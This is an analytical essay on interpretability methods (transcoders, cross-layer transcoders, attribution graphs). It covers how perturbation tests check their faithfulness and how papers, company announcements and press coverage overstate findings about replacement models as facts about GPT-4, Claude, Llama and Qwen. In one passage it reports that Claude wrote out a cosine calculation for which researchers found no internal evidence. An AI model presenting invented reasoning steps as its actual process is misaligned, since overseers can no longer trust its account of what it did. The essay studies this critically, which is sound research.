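Such a test could find a case where the simplified lookup formula and the original network disagree. With $a = 2$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = 1$, the network has $e = 2$ and returns $i = 1$, while the formula returns 0. The network's answer makes no sense as logic, because $c$ and $d$ don't differ, but a faithful description of the network would have predicted it.

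Georg Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, and thought the test might also work on real language models. But he thinks faithfulness requires more than matching behavior. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, yet an explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other. The reader accepted that people may define faithfulness this way, but said he cared only about wrong predictions.

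The reader is right that a lookup table that never fails is good enough for someone who wants to predict only the outputs. But much of the interest in interpretability comes from people who also want to monitor or remove a model's intermediate results. Their predictions can fail even when the replacement gives the same output as the original on every input. In the toy network, a monitor on the second layer's neuron would work, but the CLT graph gives no reason to put one there. Lange's two multiplying models would also respond differently if someone damaged the part that adds. There is much less to disagree about if "behaviour" includes the response to changes made inside the model.

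### How much matching every layer helps

Olah's main defence of transcoders is that they have to match the original model at every layer. Ameisen and colleagues hope that this requirement, along with broad training data, keeps the transcoders' mechanisms close to the original model's.

Matching the original model layer by layer does rule out many other mechanisms. A replacement trained only to match final outputs could pass through any intermediate states, and the SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained on KL divergence alone did pass through different ones from the original's. But Olah's memorising transcoder replaced only a single layer and still used a different mechanism within it.

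The defence is even weaker for CLTs, because a CLT can match the values at each layer without computing the later values from the earlier ones. A first-layer feature can write both. The toy CLT matched both layers perfectly even though its second layer did nothing.

Per-layer transcoders are less likely to use a different mechanism from the network's, but they still can. The residual stream contains $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ when the second layer reads it, so a per-layer transcoder could have looked up the answer from these original inputs. It learned to read the intermediate values instead, but its training objective did not require this.

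Another artificial model offers some support for transcoders that replace one layer. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), each MLP's output is by design a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder recovered these vectors better than an SAE trained on the MLP's outputs, with an average cosine similarity to the true vectors that was 52.6% higher. This comparison tests the vectors that features add to the output, but not whether the features activate for the same reasons as the model's neurons. The model was also built with the sparse form that a transcoder assumes, which ordinary language models may lack.

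The overview reports that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores on GPT-2 Small, but that per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". A researcher whose claim depends on the number of steps could therefore build a graph with each and treat any step that appears in only one as unsettled.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests another check, running the transcoders in three ways. In the first run, every transcoder receives the original model's activations. In the second, each receives what the earlier transcoders produced. In the third, only one MLP is replaced at a time. A perfectly faithful set of transcoders would score about the same in each run, so a large gap suggests that the set is unfaithful. The absence of a gap is less informative. The toy CLT has no error on any of its 16 inputs, so it would score perfectly in all three runs while still leaving out the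 second step.

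## Testing the claimed mechanism by perturbing the original model

Researchers can test a mechanism they found in an attribution graph by changing something inside the original model and checking whether the other changes match the graph's predictions. This can reveal differences in mechanism between the original and replacement models that comparing their outputs misses.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses a well-known Anthropic experiment as its example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin", and the attribution graph shows a Texas feature as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld point out that this answer came from the original model, so a replacement model that misrepresented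 the computation would tend to predict effects that never appeared.

### Changing one feature

The original model has no transcoder features to switch off. Researchers instead change an MLP's output by the amount that the feature contributes to the transcoder's version of it. For a per-layer transcoder feature with activation $a$ and decoder vector $d$, they replace the MLP's output $y$ with

$$y' = y + (M-1)\,a\,d$$

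An $M$ of 0 removes the feature's contribution, −1 reverses it, and a value above 1 strengthens it. The rest of the MLP's output stays the same, including the part the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

The original model's later layers then run on the altered residual stream, and the researchers record the new output probabilities. They can also pass the new residual stream through the transcoders' encoders to see how other features changed.

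Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns at their values from the unperturbed run, because their graphs do the same. Their tests, like the graphs, therefore miss any effect a feature has on where the model attends.

### Why a cross-layer feature can count twice

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Removing the feature by subtracting each vector at its own layer as the model runs can remove the same effect more than once, because an earlier MLP's output may be a cause of a later one's.

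Suppose a feature in layer 1 contributes 1 unit to the MLP outputs of layers 2, 3 and 4. In the original model, layer 2 outputs the 1 unit, and layers 3 and 4 each copy the previous layer's output. Removing the feature should bring all three outputs to zero.

| Layer | Normal output | Subtracting as the model runs | Constrained patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
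| 4 | 1 | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Once layer 2's output falls to zero, layer 3's does too, without further intervention. Subtracting another unit at layer 3 therefore introduces an error, which layer 4 makes larger.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They use the normal run to calculate altered MLP outputs for a range of layers, hold those MLPs at the calculated values, and let all later layers respond freely. The range has to stop before the end of the model. If it covered every layer, the researchers would set every MLP output themselves and learn nothing about how the model responds.

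The method also prevents knock-on effects inside the range. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, the change may reduce a feature in layer 3, but that reduction can't alter the outputs of the MLPs in layers 4 and 5. In the acronym prompt that ends in "DAG", the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond, such as "say DAG". Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off when the range ended before layer 13, and to shrink as the range extended toward the last layer.

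An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range after each change. This includes the knock-on effects, but it computes them with the replacement model, whose behaviour the researchers want to check. Errors also build up as the method repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

### Effects that the method nearly guarantees

Suppose the graph for the accountant prompt contains the following chain, in which the middle feature is invented:

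*accountant* (A) → *word that starts with a vowel* (B) → *say "an"* (C) → "an"

Researchers suppress A and find that B falls. This sounds like confirmation, but the change in B's preactivation is

$$\Delta h_B = (M-1)\,a_A\,w_{A \to B}$$

The graph's edge from A to B uses the same weight $w_{A \to B}$, so the experiment largely repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues write that such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen. The effect is certain if the patching range extends to B's layer. If the range stops earlier, the original MLPs in between can still respond and alter the result slightly.

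The effect on C is more informative. A fall in B reaches C only if the original MLP at B's layer responds to its altered input by writing less along B's decoder vectors. The transcoder plays no part in that response. Suppose A's activation is 4, B's is 5, the weight from A to B is 0.5 and the weight from B to C is 2. Removing A lowers B from 5 to 3, and the graph implies that C's preactivation will fall by 4. If C doesn't change, the graph is wrong about the step from B to C, even though the experiment "confirmed" the step from A to B.

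A may also have a direct edge to C, as often happens with a CLT because each feature can write to many layers. Perturbing A then changes C almost automatically through that edge, so only the rest of the change is evidence for the claimed mechanism. Similarly, if C's decoder vectors promote the output "an", suppressing C will usually make "an" less likely, whether or not the original model computes anything like C.

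Some of Anthropic's tests could easily have failed. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph showed one path from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from Jordan's name. Suppressing either group of features greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group, as we would expect if the paths were parallel.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to 8, as it would if Haiku had added 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The results supported the separation into two paths. The explanation of the last digit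 fit only one of the two answers, and Ameisen and colleagues tell readers to take it "with a grain of salt".

### How well the graphs predicted the changes

Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much each downstream feature changed. They used constrained patching over the removed feature's own layer and the next two. They then compared the changes with the graphs' influence scores, which add up all paths between two features. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.72, so the graphs were fairly good at ranking features by how much they would respond.

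The influence scores ignore whether an edge is positive or negative, so the comparison also ignored the sign of each change. A graph could get the sign of every effect wrong and still score 0.72. That score also pools all pairs of features, including those with direct edges, whose effects the method nearly guarantees. The correlation for pairs connected only through other features would be a better test, and it could be much lower.

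A similar test compared three ways to predict how much a feature matters to the output, measured by the KL divergence from removing it. Influence scores, which include indirect paths, predicted this better than direct edges alone, and direct edges predicted it better than the feature's activation.

In another experiment, the researchers compared whole internal states. They made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and subtracted each model's normal activations to isolate its response. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are largely redundant, since two responses of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

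For a single MLP with input $x$, a change of $\delta$ produces these responses:

$$\text{MLP}(x+\delta) - \text{MLP}(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{TC}(x+\delta) - \text{TC}(x)$$

The local replacement model adds the same stored error before and after the perturbation, so the error cancels out of the difference. The perturbation therefore tests the transcoder, unlike the unperturbed prompt, where the match is automatic.

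Some agreement in the residual stream is automatic, because both models carry $\delta$ forward. Agreement between the MLPs and transcoders alone may be lower. For small changes, it depends on how similar their Jacobians are. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a Gemma 3 4B MLP layer and its transcoder. Features that nearly copy single neurons accounted for almost all of this similarity, and the other features alone reached about 0.05. We can't compare the 0.3 directly with Anthropic's 0.8, because the models differ and a Jacobian gives input directions that the model seldom uses the same weight as those it uses often.

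The discrepancies between the local replacement model and the original model grew over later layers. The direction of the response drifted gradually, but its size became very inaccurate, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalisation causes the errors in size. When a perturbation makes the residual stream longer, the original model divides by a larger number, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the number from before the perturbation. Larger CLTs also agreed slightly less well on direction, which fits the earlier finding that larger transcoders match the original Jacobians less well. Per-layer transcoders had a lower error after one layer, but their errors then compounded slightly faster.

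These experiments therefore support a claim about neighbouring layers much better than a claim about a chain from layer 3 to layer 15. Yet many of Anthropic's own tests on long chains succeeded. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this tension, and elsewhere describe those tests as very coarse. A test of whether "basketball" becomes less likely is far easier to pass than a test of whether the whole residual stream is predicted correctly.

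### Choices left to the experimenter

Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb a group of features, which they call a supernode, rather than a single feature. In the acronym prompt, three features respond to "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts. For this prompt, the only relevant fact is that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. Suppressing only one would leave the other two to have the same effect. Ameisen and colleagues form the groups by hand and call the process somewhat subjective. They tried automated methods but found none that covered all the groupings they needed.

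The researchers also use strengths outside the natural range. Transcoder features are never negative, but changing the model's answer often requires setting them to negative multiples of their original values. When the researchers add a feature that was inactive, they often use a value well above its typical activation. They suspect that the experiments capture only part of each mechanism, in which case a stronger intervention would make up for the missing part. The number of features in a group also matters. The "say _A" group has only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and reversing it barely affected "DAG". Suppressing it at a strength of −5 did have an effect.

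A less favourable explanation for the need for large strengths is that the feature naturally contributes little, and most of the answer depends on something outside the graph. Very large changes also give the later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. Ameisen and colleagues reply that a mechanism can matter without being necessary, because several often work in parallel. That is a fair defence of studying the mechanism, but readers still need to know what happens at $M = 0$. Reporting the effect at 0, −1 and −5 would show how much of the result depends on the stronger interventions.

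The last choice is the end layer of the patching range, which constrained patching requires. Different features act at different depths, so the researchers try many end layers and typically report the one with the largest effect. This makes a false success more likely. If an irrelevant feature had a 5% chance of seeming to work at each of 17 layers, and the layers were independent, it would seem to work at at least one layer 58% of the time. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but finding out how much lower would require running the same search on features that should have no effect.

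### Random features as a control

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran such a control on Gemma 2 2B with a public CLT. They automatically grouped features by their responses to a few related prompts. They then tried to swap one answer for another, for example by suppressing the groups for Indiana and strengthening those for Minnesota. Each control used the same number of features from the same layers, drawn at random from outside the labelled groups. Attention was free to change, so a successful swap is stronger evidence than it would be with frozen attention.

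| Question | Pairs tested | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labelled features outperformed the random features by a wide margin in every comparison. Birardi and Paulo developed their grouping method on state capitals and applied it unchanged to the other three subjects, so the results on those subjects show that the method generalises. The individual swaps were less strictly controlled, because they tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and searched for a strength that worked. But they also searched for the best strength for the random features, and counted the best of three random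 sets.

In a separate comparison, they tried to change the answers for 49 other states to "Austin". Their feature groups succeeded in 40 cases, and groups that people had labelled by hand for the Dallas prompt succeeded in 38. Random features never succeeded. Features chosen only for their high influence in the graph succeeded in 6 cases, even with about 100 used at once. High influence was therefore not enough to change the answer reliably, and the labels carried useful information.

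On three of the four subjects, the random interventions reduced the probability of the original answer more than the labelled ones did, although they rarely led to the intended new answer. A drop in the probability of "Austin" is therefore weak evidence by itself that the suppressed features had anything to do with Texas. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence, because a random intervention is very unlikely to produce the right capital of another state.

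Even a successful swap may not test the step from Texas to Austin, because some of the groups that Birardi and Paulo strengthened contain features that promote the new answer directly. Strengthening those features makes that answer more likely almost by construction. To test the step, researchers would have to change only the state features.

*DifFRACT* compares features selected from attribution graphs with features selected because they tend to be active together, which is a harder control than random features. It uses each set to try to correct the colour that image generators give an object by default. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph's features corrected the colour more often and destroyed the object less often. They still destroyed a third of the objects, so they evidently do not control only colour.

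### Mechanisms already known by other means

Researchers can also apply circuit tracing to a computation that others have already worked out by another method. Goodfire did this with the prompts about war dates. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had earlier identified neurons in GPT-2 Small that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire built a graph for one prompt, whose starting year was 1711, and collected the 16 features that contributed most to each of the ten most likely answers. It then measured what these features promoted on about 100 prompts with other starting years.

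The match was only partial: several features favoured later years, as the neurons do, but one that ranked 14th of 137 by influence promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The study did not perturb GPT-2 itself, so it shows how far the two descriptions agree, but not which of them better predicts the effect of a change.

A more recent case includes that missing step. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in a single MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three public transcoders and found features that closely matched these neurons. Removing those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other, less closely matched features wrote to the same part of the residual stream but had no strong effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training the transcoder. Without the earlier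 work on neurons, a researcher could have included these weaker matches in the explanation.

### What a passed test leaves open

If suppressing the *accountant* feature makes Qwen-3 14B less likely to write "an", and suppressing random features of the same size doesn't, then this direction in the model's activations affects this output on these prompts. A reconstruction score could not have established this causal fact about the original model.

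It doesn't follow that *accountant* is a unit of Qwen-3 14B. Suppose the model has separate directions for "accountant" and "auditor", and the transcoder has merged them into one feature. Both words take "an", so suppressing the merged feature would still have the predicted effect. Šekrst and Geld point out more generally that the swap from Texas to California still depends on the transcoder, though less so, because the manipulated features belong to it.

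Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders, differing only in their random starting weights, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Each transcoder had 256,000 features, but only about 20,400 in one had a close match in the other, and about 12,600 of those were near copies of single neurons. A feature without a match may still describe something real, and the comparison involved no interventions. But a researcher who bases an explanation on such a feature should check whether a second transcoder leads to the same explanation.

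Passing the test doesn't establish what the feature means either. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment with natural language autoencoders, which translate an activation into English and back. Researchers edited a description so that even numbers incurred a penalty instead of earning a reward, and added the resulting difference vector to the model's activations. The model's choices changed, which the researchers took as evidence that the description had captured its belief. But the vector could also have worked like an instruction in the prompt, or pushed the model toward certain outputs. A transcoder feature labelled *accountant* raises the same problem, because a feature for professions that take "an" would also pass the test.

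Perturbing the features in a graph can't show that the graph is complete. To test completeness, researchers have to perturb what the explanation leaves out, including the error nodes. On the accountant prompt, they could replace everything outside the proposed chain with values from a prompt about a teacher and check whether the model still gives "an" a higher probability than "a".

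## How findings about replacements are reported as facts about the model

Results from replacement models usually reach the public through a technical paper, then an announcement by the developer, then the press. Each account is shorter than the last, so its writers have to leave out some qualifiers. They often omit whether a sentence describes the original model or the network that researchers trained to imitate it.

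### The 16 million features of GPT-4

Gao and colleagues write that they trained "a 16 million latent autoencoder on GPT-4 activations", where "latent" means a feature of the SAE. OpenAI attributed these features to GPT-4 itself when it announced the work in June 2024, writing that it had used its methods to "find 16 million features in GPT‑4".

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) may be useful, but its 16 million features are not a count of GPT-4's concepts. Gao and colleagues chose that number before training and could have chosen 1 million instead. About 7% of the features, more than a million, had stopped firing, which they define as not activating for 10 million tokens.

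OpenAI also presented an individual feature under the heading "GPT-4 feature", with a label and a few passages on which it fires. In the paper, Gao and colleagues warn that recognisable patterns like these can create an "illusion" of interpretability. Their example is a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits every passage on which the feature fires, and it scored well on an earlier automated test. But the label also implies that the feature fires on every other "stop", and it doesn't. Readers who see only passages on which the feature fires can't discover this. Gao and colleagues add that the problem gets worse in larger SAEs, whose features are more specific.

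OpenAI was more forthcoming about how much of GPT-4 the SAE captures. Its paper mentions in one sentence, in a section on metrics, that GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in performs like a model trained with a tenth of the compute, but its announcement put this result in a short, plainly worded list of limitations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* and Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks*, both about the announcement, reported different parts of that list.

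| Limitation in OpenAI's list | The Decoder | Tom’s Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Many features have no clear meaning | Kept | Kept |
| There is no good way to check interpretations | Dropped | Kept |
| The SAE doesn't capture all of GPT-4's behaviour | Kept | Dropped |
| The spliced GPT-4 performs like a model trained with a tenth of the compute | Dropped | Dropped |
| Full coverage may take billions or trillions of features | Kept, without "may" | Dropped |
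| The SAE covers only one point in the model | Dropped | Kept in part |

Both articles are fairly careful by the standards of technology news, but they omit the only figure for how much of GPT-4's performance the SAE preserves. Readers would learn that the method has limits but not how large they are.

The Decoder promises in its headline to show how GPT-4 "thinks", but adds "the theory goes" in the article and writes that each feature "ideally" matches a concept. Tom's Guide reports that, according to OpenAI's researchers, the features "reveal what the model is 'thinking' about". OpenAI's announcement does not make that claim, and defines features as patterns of activity "that we hope are human interpretable".

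OpenAI's announcement overstates what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do when it describes them as a way to identify features that are "important to producing any given output". SAE training doesn't reward finding such features, so a feature's importance to the output needs a separate test. Tom's Guide repeated the claim in its own words, but the exaggeration was already in OpenAI's announcement.

A simple misreading can do more damage than a dropped qualifier. One website that summarises research papers reported that GPT-4 with the SAE performed like a model trained with "only 10 % less compute", and took this as a sign of strong fidelity. The paper's figure is 10% *of* the compute, which is 90% less. If loss falls by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in compute, the true loss increase is about 22 times what the website's version implies:

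$$\frac{\ln(1/0.1)}{\ln(1/0.9)} \approx 22$$

The slip turned one of OpenAI's stated limitations into evidence of success.

### How the wording changes within one paper

Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing on March 27, 2025. Ameisen and colleagues described the method and warned that a replacement model may work differently from the original. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

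The second paper gives its own caveats before the case studies. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers call them existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in a certain context, with no guarantee that it operates elsewhere. They also warn that an indirect effect in a graph may not exist in Haiku.

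*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies these caveats to a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Based on the graph, it says that "the replacement model" performs multi-step reasoning, from Dallas to Texas to Austin. It then reports tests of the path in Haiku itself. Besides the swap from Texas to California that produced "Sacramento", suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected. Suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse.

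The case study begins with the claim that "the model performs genuine two-step reasoning internally". Describing the model rather than the replacement is justified here because the interventions were made in the original model. The claim is limited to "this example", and the case study also reports a shortcut that operates alongside the two steps.

In the paper's introduction, Lindsey and colleagues go further and write that Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps" without writing them out. "Routinely" is hard to reconcile with a set of existence proofs that they call a biased sample. They examined many more prompts than they published, so they may have good reasons for the word. But readers can't check it, and on roughly three quarters of the prompts the researchers tried, the graphs gave no satisfying account of the mechanism.

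### From the paper to the announcement

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presented both papers to the public on the same day. The table compares some of its statements with those in the paper on Haiku.

| Subject | Lindsey and colleagues | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyming poems | Features for planned words in about half of the poems examined | "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead" |
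| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut | Claude combines facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response" |
| Inducing a false answer about the invented Michael Batkin | A "seemingly random name of a sport" | Claude claims "quite consistently" that he plays chess |
| How often the method gives satisfying insight | About a quarter of prompts | Not mentioned |

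The change to the Dallas result matters most. The graph contains direct positive connections from Dallas features to "Austin", which could reflect a memorised association, but "rather than" implies that no such association was involved. The California experiment shows that the Texas step had enough influence to change the answer, but it doesn't rule out some influence from the direct connections.

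The chess claim may be accurate for one of the several interventions the researchers tried, but Anthropic left out the results that complicated it. Activating the "unknown name" features on a question about Michael Jordan did not make Haiku refuse to answer, and the interventions generally needed strengths far above the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features and connections they identified are only part of the explanation.

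Anthropic is more cautious elsewhere in the announcement. It writes that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a space shared between languages, and that this suggests "a kind of" universal language of thought. In a paragraph on limitations, it acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what the method shows may be an artefact of the tools.

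The announcement's text never mentions a replacement model or a transcoder, so readers don't learn that the tool is a second network. Instead, Anthropic compares the method to a microscope, which suggests that the researchers looked directly at Claude. A microscope can distort what it magnifies, but it doesn't learn to imitate the specimen, so the comparison gives readers no reason to ask whether the imitation works the same way Claude does.

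### The announcement in the press

Press accounts sometimes include qualifiers that Anthropic's own announcements leave out. In the *Fortune* article *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, Kahn (2025) explains that Anthropic trained "an entirely different model", the cross-layer transcoder, and that the method only approximates what happens inside Claude. He also reports that it can't capture shifts in attention, a limitation the announcement doesn't mention.

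But the qualifiers come near the end of the article, long after Kahn writes that Anthropic could "resolve several key questions about how Claude, and probably most other LLMs, work". The research covered one commercial model in depth, with some comparisons to a smaller one, and offered hypotheses that interventions supported to varying degrees. Someone who read only the first few paragraphs would think the questions were settled for language models in general.

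Kahn also writes that concepts common to several languages are embedded in "the same set of neurons", which suggests a much more complete overlap than Lindsey and colleagues found. They compared features of the transcoder, not neurons of Claude. They traced Haiku's answers to a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups they called multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. They also found that English had a privileged role.

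Kahn's account also differs from Anthropic's announcement on which problems lead Claude to invent steps. The announcement describes asking Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate. Claude wrote out a calculation, but the researchers found "no evidence at all" that it had taken place. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps did match the features. Kahn quotes the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson making almost the same remark about missing evidence, but applies it to questions so easy that Claude can answer them at once. Kahn's readers would therefore expect invented steps on easy problems.

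### Later research built on the same graphs

Researchers writing for other researchers make similar changes. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (October 2025) tests whether attribution graphs can reveal mistakes in the reasoning that Llama 3.1 8B writes out. The researchers fitted the model with per-layer transcoders and built a graph for each step of reasoning. They reduced each graph to statistics, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier on these statistics to predict whether the step was correct.

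On arithmetic problems, the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one 92% of the time. The best competing method reached 76%, and guessing would give 50%. On school-level word problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. When the researchers applied the arithmetic classifier to word problems, the figure fell to 57%. They reasonably conclude that errors leave different patterns in different kinds of task.

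In the methods section, the researchers state that all subsequent analysis concerns the "replacement model" and that their method does not directly observe the original model's reasoning circuits. Yet in the conclusion they promise "a causal understanding of how and why LLMs fail to reason correctly".

That claim rests on a small exploratory study. Given the expression (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model multiplied 7 by 14 before finishing the addition. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced the flag to a highly active feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. They also corrected another error by strengthening a feature.

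The researchers call this demonstration a proof of concept. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the output, so the effect was close to guaranteed. The experiment didn't test whether the statistics used by the classifier, such as the density of the graph, play any causal role. The main text gives no success rate across many errors and no comparison with random features.

It is also unclear whether the researchers corrected a mistake made by the original Llama 3.1 8B or by their modified version. If transcoders replaced the MLP layers during this test, as the methods section suggests, the modified model made the mistake. To support a claim about the original, the researchers would need to show that it makes the same mistake and that the same intervention fixes it. A claim about "LLMs" would also require testing other models.

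For example, Mao and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2026 study of agent memory that small models "route memory decisions before they can reliably extract or ground the underlying facts". To measure this, they removed the ten features that recurred most in the graphs for each memory operation, and compared the drop in the probability of the model's answer with the drop from removing random features in the same layers. They ran this test on prompts they had not used to choose the features. The table shows the difference between the two drops for the software package mem0.

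| Qwen-3 model | Extracting facts | Deciding what to do with a fact | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |

The contrast is large, and the same pattern appeared in a smaller and a larger Gemma 3 model. But Mao and colleagues define "no detectable signal" as no detectable contribution within the MLP pathway they traced. The abstract instead presents the result as a limit on what small models can do.

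The researchers traced each operation only on prompts where the model had performed it correctly. The smallest model must therefore have extracted facts on the extraction prompts by some means that the ten features didn't include. The computation could have passed through attention, the error terms or more features. More features is a plausible explanation because the smallest model's features were spread over ten layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing 100 features instead of 10 raised the measured effect on extraction from 0.224 to 0.358. The main text reports this check for the three larger models but not for the smallest, where it would be most useful.

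The order also depended on the software. With a second memory system, A-MEM, the smallest model did show a detectable signal for writing memories. Mao and colleagues report this and usually limit their finding to mem0, but they omit that limit in their sentence about small models.

### The substitutions that recur

The most common substitution is writing "the model" where "the replacement" is meant. It is easy to miss because both networks produce text and researchers often give them the same name. The verb "find" can be a sign of it. Researchers train an SAE's features and then inspect them, so a sentence that says they "found" those features in GPT-4 presents a finding about the replacement as a finding about GPT-4.

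Writers also describe a partial path as "the mechanism". Anthropic's account of the Dallas prompt leaves out a path that the researchers had found. In other cases the graph has a gap. When Lindsey and colleagues studied the opposite of "small", the crucial link from features for opposites to features for "large" seemed to work by changing where the model attended, which their graphs can't show. They drew the link as a dotted line and called it a kind of counterexample to their method. In the announcement, the concepts of smallness and oppositeness simply "trigger" a concept of largeness. The researchers have causal evidence for only part of the complete mechanism that this sentence seems to describe. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms weakened the "large" features and produced a synonym in each language.

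Reports often give a feature's label in place of its full behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by finding twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A transcoder feature that meant *say "during"* should have been active on all twelve, but each candidate was active on only some of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew.

Even arithmetic features, whose behaviour is unusually easy to check, can be mislabelled. Ameisen and colleagues labelled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, based on examples in ordinary text. Tests on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 showed that it detected one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. Both labels predict that the feature will fire on 36 + 59, but only the wrong one predicts that it will fire on 17 + 28. The researchers ask how much worse such errors must be for features related to refusal, for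 which no complete table of inputs exists.

Readers can also take a finding about one chosen prompt for a general one. In the paper on Haiku, the graph for a textbook description of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, showed a clear path from symptoms to diagnosis to the next question a doctor should ask. When a patient instead had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, but the listed symptoms contributed only weakly to the features for one of the two likely diagnoses. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was weighing the diagnoses against each other. A reader who saw only the first case would have too much confidence in the method and possibly in the model.

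A report that researchers found no sign of a process in a model can turn into a claim that the process isn't there. Batson is careful to limit his remark about Claude's cosine calculation to what the techniques revealed. Kahn goes further by calling the reasoning "fictitious", as do Mao and colleagues in their claim about small models. This may be the most dangerous of these changes for safety. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be only very modest evidence that it is safe, since they could easily have missed one.

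### The case for shorthand

Scientists can't restate their method in every sentence. A doctor says a scan shows a tumour without explaining how the machine turned its measurements into an image. Repeating "the local replacement model for this prompt" at every mention would make a paper hard to read, and readers might lose track of the argument.

The researchers in these cases published their caveats, often prominently, and most of the criticisms above rely on information they supplied. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and feature groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which makes it harder to adjust an explanation to fit the results. They released interactive graphs so readers could look beyond the simplified diagrams.

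An approximate graph can still lead researchers to something true. Anthropic reports that its researchers expected to show that Claude does not plan its rhymes, but changed their minds after seeing the graph. Some labels have also held up on unexpected text. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in an academic citation, which looks nothing like a sum. Haiku had to predict the year in which a journal published its 36th volume. When the researchers replaced the feature in the original model with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the label implied.

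These are good reasons to accept some shorthand, but the comparison with medical scans also shows the limits of that shorthand. Doctors can speak loosely about scans because surgeons and pathologists have compared many scans with the tissue itself, so everyone involved knows roughly how often a scan is wrong. Replacement models have no such record. The closest equivalent is interventions on the original model, which so far have confirmed some predictions and contradicted others.

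Published caveats also help only the people who read them. The finding that the method worked on about a quarter of prompts is in a long technical paper but not in the announcement, where it would have taken one short sentence and far more people would have seen it.

A reasonable rule is to keep a qualifier if dropping it would change what a reader expects to happen. Calling an SAE's feature a "GPT-4 feature" may do little harm in a discussion of which passages activate it. But replacing "about half of the poems" with "will plan" would lead a reader to expect a planned rhyme in every poem.

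### Which sentence the evidence supports

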